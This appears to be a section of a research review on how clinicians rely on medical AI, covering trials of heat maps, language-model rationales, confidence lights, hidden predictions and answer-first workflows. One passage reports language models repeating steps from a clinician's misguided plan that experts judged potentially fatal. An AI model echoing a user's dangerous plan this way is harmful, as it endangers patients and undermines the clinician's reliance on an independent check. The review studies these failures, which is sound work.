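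Another method searches a library of images with known diagnoses and shows the ones most like the patient's. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested a version that showed only images with the diagnosis the AI had predicted. If the AI called a harmless mole a melanoma, users saw only melanomas, even if some harmless moles in the library looked just as much like the patient's.

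A tool can also name the clinical features behind its output. For risk scores, developers often use SHAP. *Comprehensive application of artificial intelligence in preserved ratio impaired spirometry*, a review of AI in lung testing, describes SHAP as a way to divide a prediction among the features that contributed to it. Suppose a model estimates the average pneumonia patient's risk of death at 10%. For an 80-year-old with asthma, the estimate is 18% based on her age alone, 6% based on her asthma alone, and 10% based on both. Her age adds 8 points if it is included first and 4 points if it is included after asthma, so its SHAP value is the average, +6. By the same calculation, the value for asthma is −6. Her score of 10% looks unremarkable, but the −6 would show a doctor that the model treats asthma as protective.

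AI tools that read images need a different approach, because a single pixel means nothing to a doctor. Chanda and colleagues trained their system on features that dermatologists had marked, such as black dots at the edge of a mole. The system looks for these features first and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two that suggest it. The diagnosis therefore depends on named features, and a dermatologist can check whether they are present.

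A dermatologist may still find it hard to judge the AI's reasons, because dermatologists themselves disagree about them. Chanda and colleagues compared the features that different clinicians chose for the same image. They scored agreement as twice the number of shared features divided by the sum of the number each person chose. If two clinicians each name three features and have one in common, their score is 2 × 1 / (3 + 3), or 0.33. The average score was 0.28 between two clinicians and 0.27 between a clinician and the AI. A dermatologist whose reasons differ from the AI's therefore has little cause for alarm, since she would disagree about as much with a colleague.

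Finally, a language model can write a rationale. In the study by Xu and colleagues, one AI model diagnosed the image, and then GPT-4V, a language model from 2023 that can also analyse images, wrote reasons for that diagnosis. GPT-4V had not made the diagnosis, so its reasons could not show how the diagnosis was reached. When the diagnostic model called a harmless but irregular mole a melanoma, GPT-4V pointed out that its two halves did not match. GPT-4V seldom invented signs, but it often cited vague criteria that the image met only in part.

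A language model's explanations of its own answers have the same problem. The model writes an explanation in the same way as any other text, so the reasons may be plausible without being the ones that produced the answer. Developers sometimes display which words in the input a model gave most weight, but the review *Clinical AI in Radiology* cautions that these are not always the words that influenced the output. An explanation can still be useful if it makes claims a doctor can check. For example, she can check a claim about a mole's border whether or not the border affected the model's diagnosis.

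These explanations can expose errors only if they look different when the tool is wrong and clinicians notice the difference. Suppose a tool is right for 90 of 100 patients, and its heat map highlights an irrelevant area for six of the ten wrong outputs and nine of the 90 right ones. A doctor who sees such a map should raise her estimate of the chance of an error from 10% to 40% (6 in 15). She has a good reason to look again, but the tool is still more likely to be right than wrong. If the map highlighted irrelevant areas at the same rate for right and wrong outputs, seeing one highlighted should not change her estimate.

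### A biased model with a visible flaw

In an experiment published in *JAMA* in December 2023, Sarah Jabbour, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, and colleagues planted errors that the explanations should have revealed. AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024) summarises the experiment. The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read about patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs suddenly stop working properly, and judged whether the cause in each case was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung disease.

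According to The Hospitalist, clinicians judged two of the nine cases without AI, then six with it, and then one with advice from an imaginary colleague. The AI gave each of the three diagnoses a score from 0 to 100. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heat maps as well as the scores, while the other 231 saw only the scores.

Three of the six AI cases came with predictions from a reasonably accurate model and three with predictions from a biased one. The trial's registry entry, reproduced in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, lists three biases. Each clinician saw only one of them:

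- a high pneumonia score for every patient aged 80 or over
- a high heart failure score for every patient with a body mass index of 30 or more, the usual threshold for obesity
- a high COPD score whenever the researchers had applied a filter to the X-ray

The scores for the other two diagnoses came from the sound model.

The heat maps should have made two of these biases easy to see. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reproduces two maps for pneumonia. The sound model's map highlights part of a lung. The biased model's map highlights the collarbones, other chest bones and the spine, because bone density is a sign of age. Pneumonia is a lung infection, so even a doctor who knows nothing about AI can see that the bones are the wrong place to look. In Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023), Michael Sjoding, one of Jabbour's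 co-authors, describes a similar map for heart failure that highlighted body fat. The filter was probably a less fair test, because it changed the whole X-ray and a heat map can only highlight locations.

Clinicians were right in 73% of their assessments without AI. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* gives the figures with it:

| | Scores only | Scores and heat maps |
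|---|---|---|
| Sound model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The sound model raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and 4.4 points with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without heat maps and 9.1 points with them. Most of the fall came from clinicians diagnosing diseases that the patients did not have. The fall was about a fifth smaller with heat maps, but this difference was not statistically significant and may have been due to chance.

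Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the research team thought the flaw in the maps was obvious and was surprised that clinicians still relied on the biased model. The accuracy figures do not show whether clinicians ignored the maps, misunderstood them, or noticed the problem and trusted the score anyway. Misunderstanding is plausible, because two-thirds of the participants did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patients' characteristics. They may have taken a highlighted collarbone for a quirk of the display. Practice with such maps might have helped, but the experiment did not include any.

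The method also showed a heat map only if the score was above 50, according to BiotechHunter's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, another copy of the registry entry. If the AI had missed pneumonia and given it a low score, clinicians would have seen no map. All the planted errors were false high scores, so the experiment tested explanations only as a defence against commission errors.

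### Skin disease and the persuasive rationale

The study by Xu and colleagues appeared in *Nature Medicine* on 4 August 2026, according to Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. In one of its two parts, 623 lay people each looked at 12 photographs of moles and decided whether each showed melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI classified ten of the 12 correctly. Participants saw either the AI's prediction and confidence level alone, or a prediction explained by a heat map, similar images or a language-model rationale. About half of them answered before seeing any AI output, and the figures below are the changes in their accuracy after they saw it.

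| What lay people saw | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prediction | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Language-model rationale | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Explanations that helped people more when the AI was right also harmed them more when it was wrong. One would expect this if explanations mainly made people more willing to follow the AI and did little to help them tell good predictions from bad ones. Rationales were the most persuasive, and when the AI was wrong they did more harm than the bare prediction, a statistically significant difference. Even poor rationales persuaded people. When the AI was right, rationales that dermatologists had rated as low quality raised accuracy more than low-quality heat maps or similar images did.

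Even so, rationales produced the largest average gain, although the overall differences between the types of explanation were not statistically significant. Compared with the bare prediction, rationales raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when it was wrong. At those rates, they would raise average accuracy whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. A developer who tested only average accuracy would conclude that the rationales worked and miss that people had become worse at resisting the AI's errors.

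In the other part of the study, 153 primary care doctors looked at photographs of skin diseases and typed in up to three possible diagnoses for each. This task was far harder, and without AI their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. With AI, this rose by 21.5 points to 33%. Doctors gained most from the prediction alone (about 26 points) and least from the rationales (17.7), although this difference could easily be due to chance.

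Wrong predictions made almost no difference to the doctors' accuracy, whichever explanation they saw. Doctors were most accurate on average when they saw only the prediction, but this did not clearly help them resist wrong predictions better than the explanations did.

Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected the doctors. In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu explains that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, while a lay person uses the explanation to form an opinion. This account is reasonable, but the experiment gave the doctors little chance to be misled. They were divided among eight conditions, so only about 19 gave their own answer first and then saw any one type of explanation. Each of them saw two or three wrong predictions. If they had diagnosed 11.5% of those cases correctly beforehand,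 each group had only five or six correct answers that the AI could have overturned.

The doctors also often didn't use correct advice. The AI was right about 80% of the time, yet doctors who had its help listed the right diagnosis first in only a third of cases. Their accuracy was about 60% if any of their three diagnoses counted, so many of them apparently listed the AI's suggestion second or third. Some of their resistance to the AI's errors may therefore have been general reluctance to follow it.

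The comparison with students is better evidence that expertise matters. Xu and colleagues gave the same task to 320 medical students, who relied on the AI more than the doctors did, whether it was right or wrong.

Rationales did help the doctors in one way, by making their confidence match their accuracy more closely (a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI), even when the AI was wrong. In a clinic, a doctor who is rightly unsure can refer the patient to a dermatologist, but the experiment did not allow referrals. Among lay people, rationales made confidence match accuracy less closely when the AI was wrong.

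### Boxes and examples on chest X-rays

A 2022 experiment compared two types of explanation among 220 US doctors. Of these, 132 were radiologists and the rest worked in internal or emergency medicine. They read the same eight chest X-rays used in the earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues, with advice presented as coming from an AI system. As before, the advice was right for six X-rays and wrong for two.

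Half of the study's conditions used local explanations, which were boxes around the areas of the X-ray that had supposedly led to the advice. The other half used what the researchers called global explanations, which showed a typical X-ray of the suggested disease beside the patient's, with a note that the AI had found the two similar. Radiologists prepared both kinds to resemble the output of a very good system.

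| Doctors' accuracy | Boxes | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Advice wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Boxes clearly helped doctors more than examples did when the advice was right, perhaps because they showed doctors where to look. For instance, with the correct advice, 64% of doctors shown a box identified a rib fracture, compared with 46% of those shown a typical example. When the advice was wrong, the difference was small and could easily be chance, but there were too few wrong cases to rule out a modest effect in either direction.

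Doctors did not seem to hesitate over wrong advice. With boxes, they considered wrong advice for an average of 19.6 seconds and right advice for 19.0 seconds. With examples, the averages were 23.5 and 22.7 seconds. The researchers combined agreement and speed into a measure they called "simple trust", meaning reliance without verification. It was higher with boxes, for both right and wrong advice. The name is too strong when the advice is right, because a doctor who sees a fracture inside the box has checked the advice, however quickly, though fast agreement with wrong advice is harder to defend.

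All the doctors saw some kind of explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether explanations were better or worse than none. They may have been worse when the advice was wrong. In those cases, doctors were right about a quarter of the time, while radiologists in the earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues, which used the same X-rays, were right about half the time. But the two experiments tested different doctors, and the newer one let them accept the AI's text unchanged, which may have mattered more than the boxes.

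Another limit of explanations is that a box can draw attention only to something the AI has found, not to something it has overlooked. One of the wrong suggestions described an X-ray as normal when it showed a hiatus hernia, in which part of the stomach pushes up into the chest. Only ten of the 48 doctors who received that advice got the case right.

### Trust is not error detection

Many studies of explanations measure whether clinicians trust the tool more. Of seven imaging studies in the review *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, four found that explanations were associated with higher perceived trust. But an average trust score cannot show whether trust rose when the tool was right and fell when it was wrong.

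The melanoma study by Chanda and colleagues measured both trust and accuracy. In the study, 116 clinicians diagnosed images of moles in three phases. They worked alone in the first phase and saw the AI's diagnosis in the second. In the third, they also saw the features behind that diagnosis, named in words and outlined on the image.

The AI's diagnosis raised clinicians' average accuracy from 66.2% to 72.3%. Adding the explanation raised it to 73.2%, which was not a significant change, but clinicians' confidence rose by about 12% and their trust in the AI by about 18%.

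Chanda and colleagues also found that when the AI was wrong, clinicians agreed with it 63.0% of the time without the explanation and 67.9% of the time with the explanation. The increase was not statistically significant, and the data were compatible with anything from a one-point fall to an 11-point rise. Explanations may therefore have had no effect on error detection or made it noticeably worse, but a large improvement is unlikely. Clinicians' trust and confidence did improve, and the study's title mentions only these.

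In the third phase, the system showed clinicians how certain it was of each diagnosis. Displaying low certainty is about the simplest warning a tool can give about an individual case, but it did not change clinicians' trust, which averaged 6.95 out of 10 when certainty was high and 6.96 when it was low.

A follow-up was more encouraging about accuracy. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2024) had 76 dermatologists diagnose 16 images with the AI's predictions, then again with explanations added. Accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, a statistically significant gain but less than half an extra correct diagnosis per dermatologist. Because the explanations always came second, part of the gain may have come from seeing the same images twice. Eye-tracking showed that dermatologists examined an image more when they disagreed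 with the AI, with or without explanations. Disagreement may have made them look harder, or difficult images may have caused both.

Results for heat maps are similar. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% alone to 87.7% with the AI's prediction, but only to 88.5% when the researchers added a heat map. The review rated only eight of its studies as having a low risk of bias.

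Some experiments could not have shown whether explanations help clinicians spot wrong outputs. For example, *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* included only correct advice, a limitation acknowledged in the paper.

### Why the results differ

Wrong predictions lowered the accuracy of Jabbour's clinicians by 11 percentage points but barely lowered that of Xu's doctors. The difference in task difficulty probably explains much of this gap. Jabbour's clinicians had a baseline accuracy of 73%, so they had many more right answers to lose than Xu's doctors, whose baseline was 11.5%. The form of the answer also matters. Jabbour's clinicians had to judge three named diseases, and a high AI score for one of them directly suggested an answer, whereas Xu's doctors could keep their own diagnosis first and add the AI's below it.

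The two groups also saw the AI's output at different times. The figures for Xu's doctors come from those who had already committed to an answer, while Jabbour's clinicians saw the scores along with the case. Xu and colleagues also tested the other order, and the share of doctors they classed as deferential was 19 points higher when doctors saw the AI's prediction and a rationale before answering than when they answered first. But this classification is crude, because it covers anyone who was right only in cases where the AI was right, including doctors who ignored the AI and did not know the answer. At an accuracy of 11.5%, about three-quarters of doctors would be classed as deferential even if the AI had no influence on them.

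Expertise in a disease helps clinicians only if they can also interpret the explanation. Jabbour's participants treated respiratory failure professionally, but many had no experience of AI tools and may not have known what a heat map over the bones implied. An explanation that names a feature avoids that problem, because a dermatologist already knows what black dots at the edge of a mole mean. In the melanoma study, clinicians with more experience examining moles under magnification gained slightly more from the explanations, and those who rarely did this became less accurate.

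The experiments also differed in whether the explanation counted against the wrong answer or supported it. Jabbour's heat maps highlighted bones and fat, which was evidence of the error. Xu's rationales presented real features of a mole as signs of the wrong disease, and the boxes on the chest X-rays marked areas chosen to fit the advice. Clinicians can learn about an error from heat maps like Jabbour's if they understand them, but the other two kinds of explanation mostly give them reasons to agree with the wrong answer.

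All of these experiments used images, where a doctor who doubts the explanation still has to read the scan or photograph again. The argument for explanations is stronger for a risk score like the one that treated asthma as protective, because a doctor can recognise that mistake without working out the correct score herself. An experiment could test this by giving doctors a score with that kind of flaw, with and without the list of features, and counting how many overrode it. It would also need sound scores with surprising but valid features, to measure how often the list led doctors to reject a correct result.

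## Whether changes in display and workflow work better

A tool can mark an output as doubtful, hide it, or hold it back until the clinician has given their own answer, instead of explaining it. These changes take effect while the clinician is deciding, so clinicians do not have to remember a warning from a manual. Experiments suggest that these changes can reduce the harm from wrong outputs. But clinicians missed more disease when a tool hid its doubtful outputs, and in some experiments they used less of the AI's good advice when they answered first.

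### A traffic light beside the advice

The Lahore group that tested physicians after 20 hours of AI training later tested a change to the screen. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians worked through six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers planted serious errors in the advice for three of the cases. One group of physicians saw only the advice, while the other also saw the model's accuracy on standard medical tests, which was the same for every case, and a traffic light with a numerical rating, which could change from case to case.

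Physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three cases with errors, the gain on those cases was about 15 points. In the group's earlier trial, planted errors lowered physicians' scores by 14 points, so the cues might offset about half of such a loss, although the two trials used different models. The interval is wide, and the true gain could be little more than one point. All the physicians had already received AI training, so the cues provided a benefit beyond that training. The trial did not compare the cues with more training or better instructions.

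The registry entry for *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* explains how the software chooses the colour:

1. Three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rate their confidence in the advice.
2. The software averages the three ratings.
3. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if it is above that but below 100%, and green only if all three models give 100%.

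Suppose the benchmark accuracy is 90%. Ratings of 95%, 85% and 60% average 80%, so the light is red. Ratings of 100%, 100% and 97% average 99%, so it is orange. A single rating slightly below 100% is enough to prevent a green light, and a lot of correct advice would probably get an orange one. The thresholds are also useful only if ratings are lower for bad advice. Models that rated almost everything at 95% would hardly ever produce a red light, however bad the advice.

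We cannot tell which cue helped, because the same physicians saw both. The light is more likely to have helped, because a benchmark figure cannot show which of six recommendations is wrong, and a high figure might even make physicians trust the wrong ones more. To separate the cues, researchers would need four groups, with neither cue, only the benchmark figure, only the light, and both. A fifth group could see lights with random colours, to test whether any unusual signal makes people read more carefully.

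The cues may also work less well when errors are rare. Suppose the light turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. If half of the recommendations are wrong, as in the trial, 89% of red lights mark a real error, but if only 5% are wrong, 30% of red lights do. Physicians who found that most red lights were false alarms might start to ignore them or reject good advice because of them.

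### When the checking models share the error

The light depends on the checking models detecting ChatGPT's errors. If each of the three independently gave full marks to 20% of wrong recommendations, all three would approve 0.8% of them. If they always approved the same ones, 20% would get a green light.

One of the three checkers, GPT-5.1, is the model that wrote the advice. This probably mattered little in the trial, because the researchers had planted the errors and GPT-5.1 could detect them as easily as it could any other writer's. In a hospital, GPT-5.1 would be checking its own errors, and it might well rate them highly for the same reason it made them. Models from other companies may have learned some of the same mistakes from similar text. The trial therefore tested the light under more favourable conditions than a hospital would provide.

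A false green light could be worse than no light. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied a different reassuring signal, the sources a language model cites. They asked 46 dermatology physicians 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer with its sources and judged whether each source supported that answer. They could then change their own answer.

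On average, the sources were a useful signal of whether the AI was right. It was right 92.9% of the time when most of the physicians rating a question found at least one supporting source, compared with 65.8% when they found none. But the table shows what happened when the physician and the AI had disagreed and one of them was right.

| | At least one source seemed to support the AI | No source seemed to |
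|---|---|---|
| AI right, physician wrong: physician switched to the AI's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| AI wrong, physician right: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The numbers in the second row are small, but the difference is very large. This difference does not prove that the sources changed the physicians' minds, because physicians who already found the AI's answer convincing may have been more inclined to see support for it. Even so, people seem to have little resistance when a check that usually works fails.

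### Hiding doubtful outputs

A tool can also withhold outputs that are likely to be wrong, which researchers call selective prediction. The software gives each output a reliability score and shows only those that score above a threshold, so clinicians cannot follow the wrong advice it withholds.

Selective prediction works only as well as the confidence score used to decide which outputs to hide. Suppose a tool is right for 900 of 1,000 patients and hides the 100 outputs it scores as least reliable, 40 of which are wrong. The remaining outputs are right 93% of the time instead of 90%. But clinicians lose 60 correct outputs and still see 60 wrong ones, which have in effect passed a reliability check. A model that has learned a false pattern, such as giving every patient over 80 a high pneumonia score, may give high confidence scores to the outputs it should hide.

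Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, set this problem aside to study how clinicians respond when a tool withholds an output. They asked 259 US hospital clinicians to assess nine patients each, all with acute respiratory failure. For every patient, the clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure and COPD were each contributing, and chose treatments. They assessed the first three patients without AI and the other six with it.

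Of the AI's 135 predictions, the researchers picked out 28 that were right only 10% of the time on average. They randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all the predictions and another 134 to see the message "the model defers to you" in place of those 28. The figures below cover only the diagnoses that the 28 predictions concerned.

| | No AI | Bad predictions shown | Bad predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
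| Correct diagnoses | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Disease absent, but clinician diagnosed it | 27% | 43% | 21% |
| Disease present, but clinician missed it | 39% | 44% | 46% |

Hiding the bad predictions restored nearly all of the lost accuracy, entirely by preventing false diagnoses. Clinicians who had the bad predictions hidden missed as much disease as those who saw them, and more than they had without AI. Missed diagnoses rose from 39% to 46%, which could be due to chance, but missed treatments rose by 35% in relative terms, which was statistically significant. For patients with pneumonia, the harm from missed treatment could outweigh the benefit of fewer false diagnoses.

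When the AI showed no score for a disease, clinicians may have taken that as a sign that the patient did not have it. The researchers had tried to prevent this by having clinicians confirm beforehand that they understood the message. The scores shown for other diseases may also have drawn attention away from the one without a score. For example, a clinician who saw a high score for heart failure and none for pneumonia would think of heart failure first.

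The cases without AI always came first, so clinicians may have missed more disease with AI simply because they were tired or hurrying by then. The rate of missed disease rose by a similar amount in both groups with AI, which fits this explanation. The order of the cases would not affect the comparison between those two groups, where hiding the bad predictions clearly looks better overall.

Hiding bad predictions helped nurse practitioners and physician assistants more than physicians. Bad predictions lowered the accuracy of nurse practitioners and physician assistants by 21 points, and hiding them restored 15. Physicians lost 6 points and regained 4. These subgroups were too small for firm conclusions.

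A tool could instead show a doubtful output and make the clinician check it. According to the consultancy Emergo by UL, FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices may lead manufacturers to display confidence levels and require a check when confidence is low. Clinicians would then still see the 60 correct outputs in the example above. But clinicians in the knee experiment did worst on the low-confidence scans, so the required check would have to involve more than clicking a box.

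### Answering before seeing the AI

Clinicians who see the AI's answer first may never form one of their own. According to Columbia University's account of the skin disease study by Xu and colleagues, doctors' ability to catch errors depends on whether they think for themselves first. The obvious remedy is software that shows its output only after the clinician has recorded an answer.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's results from the start. The other eight recorded provisional answers, then saw the results and could revise. On the findings that radiologists tend to agree about, the two groups performed as follows:

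| Accuracy | AI shown from the start | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 96% | 94% |
| AI wrong | 62% | 66% |

Answering before seeing the AI's output seems to have lowered radiologists' accuracy by two percentage points when the AI was right and raised it by four when the AI was wrong. At those rates, answering first improves average accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than a third of the time, and this AI was wrong on about 6% of all findings. With so few radiologists, differences this small could be due to chance. Overall accuracy was 91% with the AI shown from the start and 90% with answers first. Only about 7% of the findings were present, so a radiologist who marked nothing would have scored higher, at 93%.

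It is clearer that people rarely changed a recorded answer. The radiologists who answered first revised only 70 of 10,560 answers, including only about 5% of those that disagreed with the AI. The AI was more accurate than they were, so they probably rejected a lot of good advice. The extra step did not add time, as both groups averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray.

People sometimes revise their first answers. In Chanda and colleagues' dermatology experiment, physicians also answered first, but when they were wrong and the AI was right, they corrected their answer in 110 of 171 cases. The veterinary radiologists would have had to reopen many small decisions on each X-ray, whereas the dermatology physicians considered one question at a time and had to rate the AI's sources before moving on. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) reports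 an intermediate rate, with individual physicians correcting 35% to 47% of their wrong diagnoses. In that study, accuracy improved substantially whether physicians received the AI's input during or after their own reasoning.

Answering before seeing the AI's advice also does not reliably protect clinicians' right answers. The dermatology physicians still abandoned 17 of the 48 right answers (35%) that the AI wrongly contradicted. In Pesapane's mammography experiment, altered recommendations misled radiologists almost as often when they decided first as when they saw the advice first.

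Seeing the AI's reading first does not always make people defer to it. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared screening in which either an AI or a person read the mammogram first and a radiologist read it second. When the first reading was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the first reader was the AI. But the AI raised more false alarms than human first readers, so final accuracy was lower with the AI (80.8%, compared with 85.0%).

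Recording an answer first is one of several "cognitive forcing functions", steps that make people stop and think. Another is asking users why the AI might be wrong. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, reviews earlier research in which such steps reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did. Users often found the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome. A hospital could make such a step compulsory, but a radiologist justifying 50 routine readings a day may soon type the same phrase each time.

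### AI that criticises the clinician's answer

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 US physicians a version of GPT-4 that compared its diagnoses with theirs. It produced a table showing who had suggested each diagnosis and the evidence for and against it. One group saw the AI's analysis before answering, and the other answered first, then pasted its answers and the case into the system.

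Physicians scored 75% on their own, 82% with the AI as a second opinion and 85% with the AI first. The difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance, but physicians who saw the AI first scored significantly higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, by 8.9 percentage points. The AI alone scored about 90%, so physicians who moved towards its answers usually gained. The trial included no planted errors, so it could not show whether answering first or reading the criticism helped physicians resist bad advice. Both AI groups could see the table, so its effect is unknown.

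After the second opinion, scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, and the drops were nearly always one point out of four. Cases took 57 seconds longer when physicians answered first, which was not a statistically significant difference. When the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions, the difference was 92 seconds and significant. At 92 seconds per case, a doctor with 20 such cases a day would spend about half an hour more on them.

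The physicians' answers also influenced the AI, although its instructions were to analyse each case independently. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician had answered first, but only 3% of the time when the AI had gone first. An AI that draws on the clinician's ideas is less likely to detect errors in them.

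When Lopez and colleagues showed language models a clinician's misguided plan, the models repeated an average of 32.1% of the steps that expert raters thought could kill the patient. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of them, and Gemini 3 Pro on a high reasoning setting repeated 11.1%. The researchers ran each model 20 times, and when they counted only the steps that a model repeated in more than half of its runs, the average fell to 5.3%. This filter cannot remove a mistake that a model makes consistently. Prompts indicating that the clinician was unsure also restored accuracy that the models had lost.

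More simply, the software could analyse the case before the clinician types anything, store the result, and reveal it after she has answered. The AI could then criticise her answer by comparing it with an analysis she had not influenced. Her answer and the AI's analysis would remain independent, but the clinician would have a second step to complete and the model would have to run a second time.

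### Testing for use errors before sale

A sensible design can have unexpected effects, so manufacturers need to test it with the people who will use it. They already test devices for use errors, such as setting the wrong dose on a pump. *Reported best practices for effective risk management of medical devices* outlines the process in the usability standard IEC 62366. The manufacturer describes the users and the setting, identifies which mistakes could cause harm, and compares those risks with limits set in advance. It then changes the design or the safety information. Formative tests during development help improve the design, and a summative test at the end checks whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

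In 2026 Rebecca Mathias and colleagues published a guide in *NEJM AI* that adapts this kind of work to AI. TU Dresden's *Guidance for safer AI-enabled medical devices* (2026) lists the seven risks it covers:

- users misunderstand an output, partly because they cannot see how the system works
- users trust the system too much or too little
- automation bias
- users lose skills
- the technology causes stress
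- use spreads beyond the intended purpose
- users make mistakes when the system changes or has several operating modes

The guide asks manufacturers to define who will use the device and where, and which tasks belong to the person and which to the system. Results should be easy to understand and fit into existing work, with training where necessary and a safe alternative if the system fails. Mathias and colleagues based these recommendations on existing standards, published research and discussions with experts, but have not yet tested them in pilot projects with real devices.

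Automation bias is harder to test for than a wrong pump setting, because an observer can see the wrong setting, but a radiologist who accepts a wrong mark from the AI presses the same button as one who accepts a right mark. A test for automation bias therefore needs to include wrong AI outputs and readings done without the AI, as the clinical experiments did. According to Emergo by UL, the FDA stresses in its guidance that manufacturers should examine how users interpret AI outputs, even if the device is physically simple to operate.

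A manufacturer could compare three designs for the AI image reader that misses cancers on scans from an older machine: a warning in the manual, a warning on the screen, and a version that withholds its result for those scans. For each design, it would count the cancers radiologists missed and the correct AI results they rejected. The test should also include ordinary scans that the AI gets wrong for no obvious reason, because a warning about the older machine might make radiologists less careful with other scans.

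A small test would be enough to reveal a dangerous screen layout, but not to choose between two similar ones. Suppose 15 radiologists each see four wrong outputs on scans they had read correctly without the tool, and they follow 15 of the 60. The estimated rate of following wrong outputs is 25%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 37%, even before allowing for differences between the radiologists.

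Laboratory tests also miss the ways people adapt a tool to their work. *Examining human-AI interaction in real-world healthcare beyond the laboratory* criticises usability rules for focusing on laboratory settings, and notes that most of their principles predate medical AI. The guide by Mathias and colleagues therefore recommends that manufacturers watch for misuse and over-reliance after sale. For example, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* found that some German radiologists could see the AI's "normal" tag in their case list before opening any cases. They used the AI software to read the cases tagged as normal, then switched to other software for the rest, partly because the other software made it easier to review cases with colleagues. As a result, they often worked without the AI viewer on mammograms that the AI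 had not classed as normal.

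## Whether the findings hold in working hospitals

Most of the experiments described so far were vignette studies, often with planted errors, and they ended when the clinician gave an answer, which in a hospital is one step in a patient's care. Trials with real patients show that some AI tools improve average results, but few researchers have recorded what clinicians did when the tool was wrong.

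### What changes outside the laboratory

Some differences from the experiments should make wrong advice less harmful in hospitals. Working tools are wrong less often than simulated ones, and a doctor treating a real patient has a stronger reason to check the advice than a study volunteer does. Colleagues and later tests also catch mistakes. If a radiologist accepts a false mark on a mammogram, for example, the woman has more tests. These usually show that she does not have cancer, though only after some weeks of worry and perhaps a biopsy.

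Later tests help much less when the AI and the radiologist both miss a cancer, because nobody orders them. Hospitals are therefore probably better at correcting commission errors than omission errors.

Other differences could make wrong advice more harmful. Clinicians are often short of time. In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), a clinician in Nairobi estimates that staff at her clinic may see five or six patients an hour. Doctors who use AI every day may also lose some of the unaided skill they need to notice its errors.

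Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, argue that researchers have concentrated too much on whether clinicians trust and follow AI, and on how well they do the AI's own task. They raise four objections:

- Clinicians often follow part of a recommendation, which a yes-or-no measure of reliance misses.
- A tool may appear at a different point in real work, for example after the doctor has already ordered treatment.
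- The AI's task may be a small part of the clinician's. A wrong diagnosis might still lead a doctor to run a useful test or see the patient again sooner.
- Clinicians may find uses that nobody planned, such as explaining a decision to a colleague.

This is a position paper without new data, but the third objection applies to several of the experiments, which did not let unsure doctors order another test or refer the patient. The objection is weaker for omission errors, because a doctor who gets an all-clear from the tool has no reason to order another test.

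Sivaraman and colleagues propose that studies still measure reliance, but in realistic work, and also measure whether clinicians achieve their goals. By that standard, a field study should record whether patients did better. To test whether clinicians are a safeguard against the AI's errors, it should also record what happened when the AI was wrong.

### Trials with patients

The Swedish breast screening trial meets the first requirement better than the second. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. Sánchez reports that the final analysis counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group.

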